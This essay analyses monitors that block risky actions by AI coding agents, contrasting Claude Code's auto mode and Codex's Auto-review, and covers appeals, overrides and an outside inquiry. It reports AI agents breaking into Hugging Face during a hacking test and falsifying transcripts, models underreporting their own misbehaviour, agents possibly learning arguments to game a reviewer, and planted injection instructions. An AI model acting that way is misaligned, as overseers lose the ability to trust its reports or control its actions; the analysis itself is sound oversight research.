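Few banned users appeal, and those who do are not a random sample. An innocent person has a good reason to appeal, but may not if the notice never arrived, the form seems pointless or a new account takes two minutes to open. An abuser who runs thousands of fake accounts probably won't write thousands of appeals, while one with a valuable account has a strong reason to appeal. The importance of this can be seen by comparing two hypothetical companies that each ban 1,000,000 accounts, receive 35,000 appeals and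 reverse 3,500 bans.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful bans | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongly banned users who appeal | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly banned users who win | 3,500 | 3,500 |
| Rightly banned users who appeal, all of whom lose | 31,000 | 25,000 |
| Reversal rate | 10% | 10% |
| True error rate | 0.5% | 10% |

Company B makes 20 times as many mistakes as company A, but the two companies publish identical figures. Most of company B's wrongly banned users never appeal, and most of those who do appeal lose. A company could lower its reversal rate by making its reviewers stricter, without making its bans more accurate. A high reversal rate can result from either careless bans or careful reviews.

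Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the Digital Services Act provides to a self-graded error rate. That may well be true, but differences between platforms show how far off the figure can be. SHEIN's sellers probably appeal mainly when they have proof that a product is allowed, so its 93.5% reversal rate doesn't mean that nearly all its decisions are wrong. YouTube's 9.6% rate may partly reflect the many complaints that it considers unfounded.

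The success rate also varies with who complains. Arimont (2026), in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament, cites a HateAid study in which 24% of internal complaints against negative decisions succeeded in 2024 but only 7.2% in 2025. HateAid was testing what happened to content it had reported as illegal, so its complaints differed from those of people trying to recover an account. Its complaints are also a small part of the millions counted in the official figures.

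A company could measure its error rate by reviewing a random sample of bans. If 50 out of 1,000 proved wrong, the true rate would probably lie between about 4% and 6.5%. Michigan came closer to this than any of the companies, because it reviewed tens of thousands of findings whether or not people had appealed. The 85% figure for MiDAS is therefore much better evidence of an error rate, though it depends on the agency's own judgement of which findings were wrong.

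### Answering suspicion in advance

Security researchers can sometimes explain their work before a monitor flags them, through verification schemes such as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. A company that knows someone tests systems for a living has less reason to treat their request for exploit code as a sign of an attack.

The opening section imagined 5,000 innocent security professionals. The monitor wrongly flags a fifth of them, or 1,000. Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 obtain verification, and the operator then flags verified professionals at the 1% rate that applies to innocent users overall. It would wrongly flag 40 verified professionals and 200 of the 1,000 unverified ones. The group's wrong alerts would fall from 1,000 to 240 without the operator revealing anything about the monitor.

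Verification mostly confirms identity and occupation. It can't show that a particular client agreed to a test, or that the account holder was the person using the account that day. An attacker may pass the check with a stolen identity, or misuse access obtained honestly, so the operator still has to monitor verified users. Applicants who are wrongly rejected also need a way to challenge the decision.

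People who don't join the verification programme may end up worse off. Suppose that, besides the 1,000 innocent professionals, the monitor flags 300 abusers for similar activity, and that none of the abusers obtains verification. Before the programme, about 77% of these flagged people were innocent. Afterwards, those without verification are 200 innocent professionals and 300 abusers, so only 40% are innocent. A reviewer would have good statistical grounds to be more suspicious of anyone without verification, even though the 200 professionals had not changed what they were doing.

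Some users will have good reasons not to be vetted by the operator. A hobbyist may have no employer to vouch for them, and a researcher who works under a pseudonym may not want to give a company their legal name. The operator can allow for this by accepting other evidence on appeal, such as a signed authorisation from the system's owner or proof that the user owns the device.

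## Whether an AI agent can answer a monitor that blocks it

A monitor can check each of an AI agent's actions before the agent carries it out. If the monitor rates an action as too risky, it blocks that action but leaves the agent running. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described such monitors for their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Both monitors give the agent a reason for each block, but neither company describes a way for the agent to get a blocked action reconsidered by arguing for it.

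Before these monitors existed, users either approved risky actions themselves or turned off the requests for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests, and that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Anthropic's log of its agents' mistakes includes one agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

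### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026. Many actions never reach its monitor, because the agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without a check. The monitor checks riskier actions, such as shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The monitor is a language model that works in two stages. First, it reads a record of the session and answers only whether to block the action, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the model rereads the record, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.

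The record contains the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and other requests the agent sends to outside software. Claude Code removes everything else the agent wrote and everything the tools returned. The monitor therefore judges a deletion by the delete command and the user's request, without seeing why the agent thought it was safe. It treats anything the agent chose to do on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the copies on their own machine, so the monitor should block a deletion on the shared server.

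Anthropic tested the monitor on real actions from its own employees' sessions and on synthetic attempts to leak data. In the overreaching actions in the table, the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic took these from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions let through (52 real actions) | Data leaks let through (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
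|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the number of wrong denials from about 850 to 40, but lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% figure is about 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's permission. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed set of code changes), and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

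A wrong-denial rate of 0.4% can still affect many sessions. If an agent takes 200 checked actions and errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong denial is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), written for Anthropic, quotes the software company Gusto as reporting that roughly 10% of one team's session transcripts included a denial. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the monitor is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But a monitor that caught nothing dangerous and wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions would produce the same 10% if each session had about 26 checked actions. Someone would have to review the denials to show that they were useful.

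Anthropic began making auto mode the default on its individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the tests behind the change. In one, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding project in which a permission request contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused only about 5%. Because the testers were not working on their own code, they risked less than a real developer would, which may exaggerate auto mode's advantage.

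Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so some of this difference may come from the kinds of work they do in each. Anthropic had changed the monitor since publishing the 0.4% figure, but the announcement gives no new rate of wrong denials.

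### Auto-review in Codex

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. It has to ask before doing anything outside those limits. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, which sends these requests to a second agent instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the main agent's training to complete tasks creates pressure to treat a boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

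A snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI illustrates the result. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and Auto-review checked the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The proportions vary with the work and with how an organisation sets up the sandbox.

Auto-review receives more information from the agent than auto mode's monitor does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing information through read-only actions, but rarely does.

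The agent can also argue for an action in advance. Before Auto-review existed, OpenAI (2025) instructed Codex to attach a justification when asking to leave the sandbox. A later change to Codex's published code, *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, keeps this justification in the request that the reviewer reads. But the agent has to write it before knowing what the reviewer will object to, which is the same difficulty a special advocate's client faces.

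Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on invented cases. It denied 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of actions prompted by instructions an attacker had planted in material the agent read. The 90.3% is not comparable to auto mode's 83%, because Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions.

In a test of how often it gets in the way, Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that OpenAI's own users had approved in March 2026. The other 0.9% would be the rate of wrong denials if users approved only harmless actions, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands too. Suppose users approved 10,000 requests and Auto-review denied 90 of them. If every request was harmless, all 90 denials were wrong, a rate of 0.9%. If 50 of the requests were dangerous and Auto-review denied 45 of those, only the other 45 denials were wrong, and the rate is 45 out of 9,950 harmless requests,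 or about 0.45%.

The snapshot leaves the same uncertainty. A denial rate of 0.9% among 720 reviewed actions would produce six or seven denials, and the snapshot shows seven. Users might therefore have approved nearly everything that Auto-review stopped. Auto-review is stopping a lot of harmless work if those users were careful, but it may be catching what they missed if they were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers.

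### Complying with a denial and challenging it

When the monitor denies an action in Claude Code's auto mode, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task without trying to get around the block. If the monitor denies three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If Claude Code is running without a user interface, it ends the process instead.

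Codex similarly instructs its agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround, and to find a substantially safer alternative or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. If a review times out, Codex tells the agent that the timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. Trębacz and colleagues report that in more than half of cases the agent found an acceptable solution after a denial.

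All of this describes how an agent complies with a denial. To challenge the denial, the agent would have to argue that its original action was acceptable. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old test data. The agent lists the databases and finds one called orders_copy, which a test script made last week, according to its creation record. The agent proposes deleting it. Auto mode's monitor receives the user's request and the delete command, but not the list or the creation record. It blocks the deletion because the user never mentioned orders_copy.

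The agent can comply by deleting the test files in the project folder but not the database. The user gets most of what they asked for, and nobody discovers that the denial was wrong. An agent's switch to a safer route is therefore weak evidence that the monitor was right, and the four agents that found a safer route in OpenAI's snapshot may or may not have been avoiding a real danger.

To challenge the denial, the agent would have to point to the creation record, but Claude Code removes the agent's messages before the monitor reads the session. Repeating the command would give the monitor almost no new information. The agent can ask the user, who can make the argument because the user's reply does reach the monitor.

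If a Codex agent explained a blocked action in a visible message, the reviewer would probably see the explanation with the agent's next request. But OpenAI presents that request as a chance to propose something safer, not as an appeal, and an agent that keeps asking for the same thing is likely to trigger the limit on denials. Users can authorise a retry themselves.

### What an agent could add

The strongest reason to let an agent answer is that it may have read information the monitor lacks. Anthropic acknowledges this drawback of its design. If an agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the monitor can't determine whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up.

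An agent's objections would also help a developer find mistakes. At present, a developer can miss a wrong denial because the agent found another way to finish the task. Even if the monitor never received the objections, employees could read them to find kinds of harmless action that it often blocks. As with appeals against account bans, measuring the error rate would still require a random sample.

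Showing a monitor the agent's side does not always improve its decisions. When Anthropic gave its monitor the agent's messages and the tool results as well, the monitor became worse at detecting overreach. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to influence the decision by how it describes things. When the monitor received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

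This result supports Anthropic's choice, but it doesn't show that the agent's messages made overreach harder to detect, because the test added the tool results at the same time. Anthropic gives no figures for the test and describes only its effect on detecting overreach. The longer record might also have prevented some wrong denials, as it would in the case of orders_copy.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested more kinds of information. They built 102 tasks in which a user asks an agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a harmless version with the same request and command but a safe tool. A good monitor would block the command in the harmful version and allow it in the harmless one.

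They also built a system, Caper, that runs each command in a sealed copy of the agent's workspace. Caper records which files the command changed, whether it read any passwords and whether it tried to reach the network. A language model, the approver, then decides whether to keep the changes. If it refuses, Caper restores the workspace and gives the agent a reason. The table shows how the approver performed when given different information.

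| What the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and the observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

The dialogue, which included tool results, made the approver more cautious but no better at recognising harmless commands. A prediction of a command's effects prevented more harm but left the approver unsure, and the approver still blocked most of the harmless twins. It could tell harmful commands from their harmless twins only when it was shown the observed effects. An agent's assurance that a command is safe resembles the prediction, because the agent usually hasn't seen the command's effects either.

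When the approver already had the observed effects, adding the dialogue seems to have made its decisions slightly worse, with harm in eight tasks instead of one. This may not hold for other kinds of work. In these tasks the user never wanted the protected file changed, so the approver could recognise the damage without knowing the request. When a user has asked for files to be deleted, the same effects may be what the task requires. Wu and colleagues also ran each task only once.

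Akbir Khan and colleagues tested explanations more directly in an older paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They asked judges to choose between two answers to a question about a story the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time when two language models that had read the story argued for opposite answers, compared with 60% without any help. A single model arguing for one answer, which could be the wrong one, helped less. The debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

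An agent defending its own command resembles the single adviser because it argues for one answer unopposed. A developer that wanted its monitor to consider arguments would therefore do better to have a second model argue the other side. The comparison has limits because Khan and colleagues used models that are now old, and their questions were about stories, not computer commands.

### Why the agent's word is a poor guide

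Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the monitor mainly because the agent might talk it into a bad decision. The agent could claim that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a file was definitely its own. Such claims can be honest mistakes, because the agent may have misunderstood its instructions.

Most of the misses Anthropic examined happened because the monitor gave too much weight to something that looked like consent. An agent that could write to the monitor would give it more apparent evidence of consent, and in the dangerous cases the agent often believes it has permission.

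An agent might also leave out evidence against itself. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four language models a way to report their own misbehaviour to an AI or human monitor. The models answered mathematics and science questions that came with either a deliberately misleading hint or what looked like a leaked answer. They also gave personal advice after reading details such as the user's age. OpenAI's GPT-5 read each session and decided when the model had misbehaved.

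When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that GPT-5 had identified. When the instructions rewarded reporting, the models filed more reports than there were cases, but reported none of the most serious ones. They also preferred the monitor that seemed most lenient. In a serious case, one model called its own misbehaviour minor and said that an AI monitor would avoid the burden of human oversight, though its instructions had not mentioned such a burden.

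The study has weaknesses as evidence about denials because it used 50 questions for each kind of misbehaviour, relied on GPT-5's judgement, and tested models reporting on themselves rather than defending an action that a monitor had blocked. It still gives a developer good reason not to depend on an agent to volunteer unfavourable facts.

An agent could also learn from repeated appeals what the monitor will allow. If it can resubmit an action with a new argument each time, it will eventually find an argument that works. Agents often start each session without memory of the last, which reduces the risk. But a developer that trains later models on records of successful sessions could accidentally teach them the winning arguments. The limits on repeated denials help, and Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI also watches for attempts by Codex to game the reviewer.

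### An AI system's standing to object

Courts let people answer allegations partly because people have rights, whether or not their answers improve the decision. This reason would apply to an AI agent only if the agent's interests mattered morally. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document on how the company wants its models to behave, treats Claude's moral status as unresolved.

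The constitution allows Claude to disagree with the people it works for, but only by legitimate means. Claude can raise concerns in the conversation, propose an alternative, ask for further authorisation or decline to take part. It may not use deception or sabotage, or resist being shut down. An agent in auto mode may therefore tell the user that it thinks a denial is mistaken and ask for permission, but it may not disguise the blocked command to get it past the monitor. The objection goes to the user and does not by itself oblige the monitor to reconsider.

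Even if AI systems have morally important interests, blocking a single command gives little reason to grant the agent a hearing. People lost benefits and work because they were on the No Fly List. When a monitor blocks a command, the user bears the delay, and it is hard to say what the agent has lost. The argument from moral standing is stronger for decisions to retrain or retire a model, which would affect the model much more directly.

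Even a small chance that AI systems have such interests is a reasonable argument for recording their objections, since doing so takes almost no effort. It doesn't justify letting the agent influence the decision, because wrongly releasing a blocked command can harm people whose moral standing nobody doubts.

Lord Phillips's point in *AF* about public trust is a reason to explain denials to the user, even if agents have no interests. A user whose agent keeps stopping for no apparent reason may lose trust in the monitor and turn it off. An employee at Gusto told Vorwerck that auto mode's denials made sense to him because the monitor explained them.

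### Citing facts without pleading

A developer could let the agent cite facts that the monitor can check, without letting it argue. After a denial, the agent would fill in a short form, with no free-text field, that identifies a record and where to find it. In the orders_copy example, it would name the database's creation record. The monitor, or a simple program working for it, would look up the record and reconsider the deletion once. If the record did not exist or contained something else, the denial would stand.

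Parts of this already exist. Anthropic now lets its monitor check whether the destination of a code upload is public or private, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It added this kind of context after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the monitor with synthetic attacks. The monitor's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, which Anthropic attributes mainly to the extra context. But the monitor always collects the same kinds of facts, and a form would let the agent point to others the designers hadn't thought of.

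The value of a second review depends mostly on how often it reverses a correct denial. Suppose a monitor with auto mode's published error rates checks 10,000 harmless actions and 100 dangerous ones. It wrongly denies 40 harmless actions and correctly denies 83 dangerous ones, and the agent challenges every denial. Suppose the second review reverses 60% of the wrong denials, but also 10% of the correct ones if the monitor reads arguments, or only 1% if it checks facts.

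| What the second look considers | Harmless actions released | Dangerous actions released |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's arguments | 24 | 8 |
| Facts the agent cites | 24 | 1 |

Letting the monitor reconsider a denial based on the agent's arguments is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous action does less than three times as much harm as wrongly denying a harmless one. If the monitor checks facts instead, the limit is 24 times. The percentages behind these limits are invented, but they show why a small difference in how easily the monitor reverses a denial can determine whether reconsidering is worthwhile. A wrong denial often means only one retry, while losing a live database can harm a company far more than 24 retries would. A developer should therefore exclude actions that nobody can undo from reconsideration, or have a person confirm them. A second look is worth more where the agent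 is working alone and has no safer route, because a wrong denial can then end the whole task.

The facts used to answer a monitor have to come from somewhere the agent can't alter. An agent that can edit a settings file could mark a live database as a test copy and then cite the file. A creation record kept by the database system would be better evidence, if the agent doesn't have permission to change it. Files can also contain instructions planted by an attacker, so the checking program should return only a date, a name, or a yes or no, rather than the file's text.

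Even an accurate record can mislead the monitor. The creation record may show that a test script made orders_copy, but someone may since have stored the only copy of a customer's orders there. Whichever record the agent cites, the monitor should look up a few standard facts, such as whether a backup exists and who has used the database recently. Caper's trial runs provide independent evidence, but only about what happens inside the sealed workspace. Once a command has sent a message or changed a database on another server, Caper can't reverse it.

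Some denials depend on what the user meant, which no record can settle. If a user writes "Clean up the PR" and the agent tries to overwrite the shared history, a log can show that this would remove another developer's work, but not whether the user had agreed to that. The agent can help by asking the user, naming the branch and the work that would be lost.

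## How overseers and outsiders can challenge a monitor of AI agents

When an agent asks its user about a denied action, the user can often settle the matter by naming that action in the reply. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise an agent to force-push, which means overwriting a repository's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. The user's employer and the monitor's developer can also correct the monitor, but they see different things and have different controls.

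### What a user can overrule

Claude Code lists recent denials in its permissions menu. The user can mark one for retry, and Claude Code then tells the agent that it may try again. Some rules, including a built-in one against leaking data, apply regardless of what the user asks for.

A user needs to know what the monitor blocked and why to overrule a denial sensibly. Most sessions now show only the words "Blocked by classifier", because the monitor scores each action on an internal severity scale and writes no explanation. Some sessions still provide a short explanation, but users can't choose whether they get one.

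For a shell command, the list of denials shows the agent's own description but not the command itself. Anthropic hides these descriptions from the monitor, but a hurried user may read only the description before overruling a denial. The full command appears in the conversation, and an organisation can capture it automatically with a small program called a hook.

In Codex, a user can approve a denied action by typing /approve and picking it from up to ten recent denials. OpenAI limits this approval to one retry of exactly the same action. The reviewer checks the retry too, with the user's approval taken into account, and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. This works much like an appeal in which the user's consent is the new evidence.

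### What an organisation and a developer can change

An organisation can stop the same wrong denial from recurring by editing the monitor's rules. By default, auto mode trusts only the project folder and its connected repository, so it may block an upload to the organisation's own storage. An administrator can list the organisation's repositories, storage and internal domains in ordinary sentences, which the monitor reads as part of its instructions.

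The administrator can also edit three lists, which contain hard-deny rules, soft-deny rules and exceptions. Hard-deny rules always block an action. Soft-deny rules block it unless the user has clearly asked for it or an exception applies. Employees can add their own entries but can't remove the company's. Because an employee's exception can override a company's soft-deny rule, a company that wants a firm ban has to use a hard-deny rule or a separate permission setting that blocks the action before it reaches the monitor.

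Editing the lists can also weaken the monitor by accident. If an administrator adds one soft-deny rule and leaves out the marker "$defaults", Claude Code discards every built-in soft-deny rule, including the one against force-pushing. Claude Code ignores monitor rules in a project's own settings files because otherwise anyone who could change those files could grant the agent exceptions.

By default, Codex leaves reviews to the user, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* explains that an administrator can require Auto-review and replace the part of its policy that covers the company's trusted systems and local rules. The company's version overrides an employee's, and OpenAI's general instructions to the reviewer stay in place. But if Codex can't download the company's settings and has no valid saved copy, it runs without them. Anyone investigating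 a denial therefore needs to know which policy was in force.

Only the developer can change the underlying model and the fixed instructions. Anthropic, for example, used to let agents in auto mode push code only to certain branches, but from version 2.1.211 it allowed pushes to nearly any branch of the project's repository. A change like this removes a class of denials for everyone. But a company that solves its own problem with a local exception may never report the problem, so the developer may not learn that the default rule was too strict.

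### What published rules give away

OpenAI publishes the policy for Codex's reviewer in two files, policy.md and policy_template.md, in the open-source Codex repository, so anyone can read it. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises the policy's four risk levels. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead when the policy allows, high-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer always denies critical ones. Claude Code users can print its built-in rules with the command "claude auto-mode defaults".

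Two large developers thus operate monitors whose rules are public. Publishing the rules probably has few drawbacks, because they mostly describe the harm itself. An agent that avoids a denial by not deleting shared data has done what the rule is meant to achieve, like the driver who slows down for a speed camera. Users also usually want the monitor to work, since it protects their own files. And an attacker could study the monitor anyway by installing the product and testing it.

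Even when the rules are published, nobody can predict from a sentence about "irreversible damage" exactly how a language model will judge a particular command, and Anthropic doesn't disclose its severity scale. The published policy may also help attackers who plant instructions in a web page for an agent to read, because they can learn from it which actions the reviewer treats as less risky. A company has good reason to keep its own additions to the policy private, since a list of trusted internal systems would help an intruder.

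The case for secrecy is stronger when a monitor looks for misuse by the account holder, who may want to defeat it. Even then, an operator can publish what it forbids without publishing how its model recognises violations, as Codex's policy shows.

### When the provider's own monitor intervenes

A business that can edit every rule in auto mode may still face a monitor it can't inspect. AI providers check requests to their models for misuse, and this check can reject the request that Claude Code sends to auto mode's monitor. Claude Code then blocks the agent's action but doesn't add it to the list of recent denials, and the user sees that the monitor reached no verdict. Anthropic gives instructions for running the action anyway, but adding an exception to auto mode's rules wouldn't help, because those rules don't govern the provider's check.

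In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in to its systems by OpenAI agents that had been taking a test of hacking skills. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) reports that AI safeguards obstructed the investigation. According to ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*, the company complained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face moved the work to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. It didn't name the providers that had refused its requests, so it is unclear what explanation they gave, if any.

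The outside researchers who later studied the incident at OpenAI's offices met the same obstacle. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI's cyber classifiers at first interfered with their use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records. OpenAI then gave them access without those classifiers, and they considered this access crucial. They could explain their purpose directly to the company that ran the monitor, which most customers can't do during an emergency.

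### Why an approval proves little

When users overrule a denial, they give a developer little evidence that the monitor was wrong, because people approve most requests, including dangerous ones. Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests before auto mode existed, and Anthropic's paid testers approved about 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

In the previous section's example, the monitor wrongly denies 40 harmless actions and correctly denies 83 dangerous ones. Suppose users review all these denials and approve 95% of the harmless actions and 86% of the dangerous ones.

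| | Wrong denials overruled | Correct denials overruled | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users approve 86% of dangerous actions | 38 | 71 | 35% |
| Users approve 20% of dangerous actions | 38 | 17 | 69% |

About 33% of all the denials were wrong. Among the denials that inattentive users overruled, 35% were wrong, so their approval is very little evidence that a denial was mistaken. Real users may do better, because overruling a denial takes some effort and the denial warns them of a possible danger, a warning the testers didn't get. But even if users approved only a fifth of the dangerous actions, nearly a third of their overrides would be mistakes.

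A permanent exception can do more damage than a single approval. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program. It attributes careless approvals to tiredness, a lack of expertise, or both. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these permissions, but narrower ones still let commands through unchecked unless the user changes a setting. An organisation could let users approve one retry themselves but require a second person to approve a permanent exception.

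### A record of each override

An override becomes useful evidence if someone records why the user overruled the monitor and what happened afterwards. Suppose the user overruled the denial in the previous section's orders_copy example. The record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | Delete the database orders_copy, with the full command |
| Alert | Denied on 3 November as destructive, with the monitor's version and the rules in force |
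| Decision | The user approved one retry after reading the full command |
| Reason | A test script made the database on 27 October, the access log shows no other use, and a backup exists |
| Outcome | By 3 December nobody had needed the data |

Codex already produces part of the record needed to challenge a monitor. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a review record that includes the proposed command, the decision, the level of risk and the reviewer's rating of how far the user authorised the action. It can also include the reviewer's reasoning. By default, Codex saves review transcripts on the user's computer in ~/.codex/sessions, and users can ask Codex to analyse them. The user still has to supply the reason for an override, and someone has to check the outcome later.

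A good reason for overriding an alert includes a fact that the monitor lacked or misread and that another person can check. "I needed this to work" is a poor reason, because it would be equally true of a dangerous action. A good reason also suggests a remedy. If most overrides of one rule concern the same storage system, an administrator can add that system to the trusted list. If they come from many different companies, the developer probably needs to change the rule.

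A small number of good outcomes isn't enough to justify removing a rule. If 40 overrides caused no damage, the true rate of damage could still be as high as about 7%. The records also don't show what would have happened when users accepted a denial, since those actions never ran. An organisation could run a random sample of the denied commands in a sealed copy of the workspace, as Wu and colleagues did with Caper.

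These records create security and privacy risks because commands can contain passwords or customers' data, and a full history shows managers how each employee works. An organisation should remove the secrets, limit who can read the rest and delete it after a fixed period.

### People affected by someone else's agent

An agent may affect someone who never used it, for example by canceling another passenger's booking or changing a colleague's file. That person usually has no access to any of these controls or records. Their complaint may well be the opposite of the user's, that the monitor allowed an action it should have blocked.

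In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined public documents for information about such situations. They chose 63 items published since 2020 on systems that can take actions: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. One researcher judged whether each item clearly described certain functions.

An item counted as clearly describing recovery only if it included a way to undo, pause, compensate for or otherwise repair an effect outside the system. Retrying the task did not count. To clearly describe contestability, an item had to explain how a person could challenge an action and obtain a review or remedy. A feedback form with no documented review counted as partial at most.

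| Function | Clearly present | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tools the agent acts through | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or records of its actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Recovery did not apply to one item. Only one item clearly described contestability, and it was a general paper on designing AI systems that people can challenge, not a description of a working agent. Yet 30 items clearly acknowledged effects on third parties.

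Affected outsiders depend on published information to find out where to complain, and the study is better evidence about that information than about how many agent systems have a complaints procedure. It doesn't show that only one system in 63 has one, because the researchers deliberately chose detailed technical sources, and a paper that introduces a benchmark has little reason to describe how customers complain. Companies may also have procedures they don't publish. Only one person coded the sources, so another coder might have drawn the line between "partial" and "unclear" differently.

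Shi and DiFranzo argue that an outsider without notice of the action and an identifier for it can't even locate the process for contesting it. Suppose an agent cancels a woman's train ticket while reorganising a group booking. She may know only that the ticket has disappeared. The train company sees a normal cancellation, and her colleague's employer can't easily find the event among thousands of agent actions. An invented notice could solve this:

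> An AI agent working for Harrow Ltd cancelled your seat on the 09:10 train to Leeds on 12 November, as instructed by the person managing your group booking. You can have this reviewed by contacting Harrow's travel office by 10 November and quoting reference 7K2-418.

The notice identifies the action, the organisation responsible and the authority it relied on. It doesn't disclose the colleague's conversation with the agent or the monitor's rules. But the reference must lead to a record that still exists. If the only copy is in a folder on the colleague's laptop, the colleague can delete it before she complains. The employer would have to keep its own copy for at least as long as it accepts complaints.

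### Outsiders who reread the logs

When an incident involves hundreds of agents, outsiders may need to examine the records themselves. Explanations differed for why the agents in the Hugging Face incident acted as they did. Lex (2026), in *OpenAI and Hugging Face security incident*, summarised OpenAI's first account as saying that the agents wanted the solutions to their test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that they seemed mainly to want to understand the program that scored the test. The agents already had a way to generate the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. If METR is right, storing the solutions more securely would not have removed the agents' main motive.

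Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They could read more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. It provided a much broader set after METR noted that the data was incomplete. Like special advocates, METR had to press for more disclosure, but unlike them it could publish its conclusions.

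OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its own investigation was sound. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

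METR couldn't test its explanation by putting the main model involved in a similar situation and changing one detail, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident (OpenAI, 2026). According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR believes a thorough investigation requires the ability to run such tests on every model involved and to search the training data.

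Agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. The changes METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which could have made the agents' motives look more innocent than they were. METR's account is therefore provisional, though it rests on far more evidence than an outsider would normally get.

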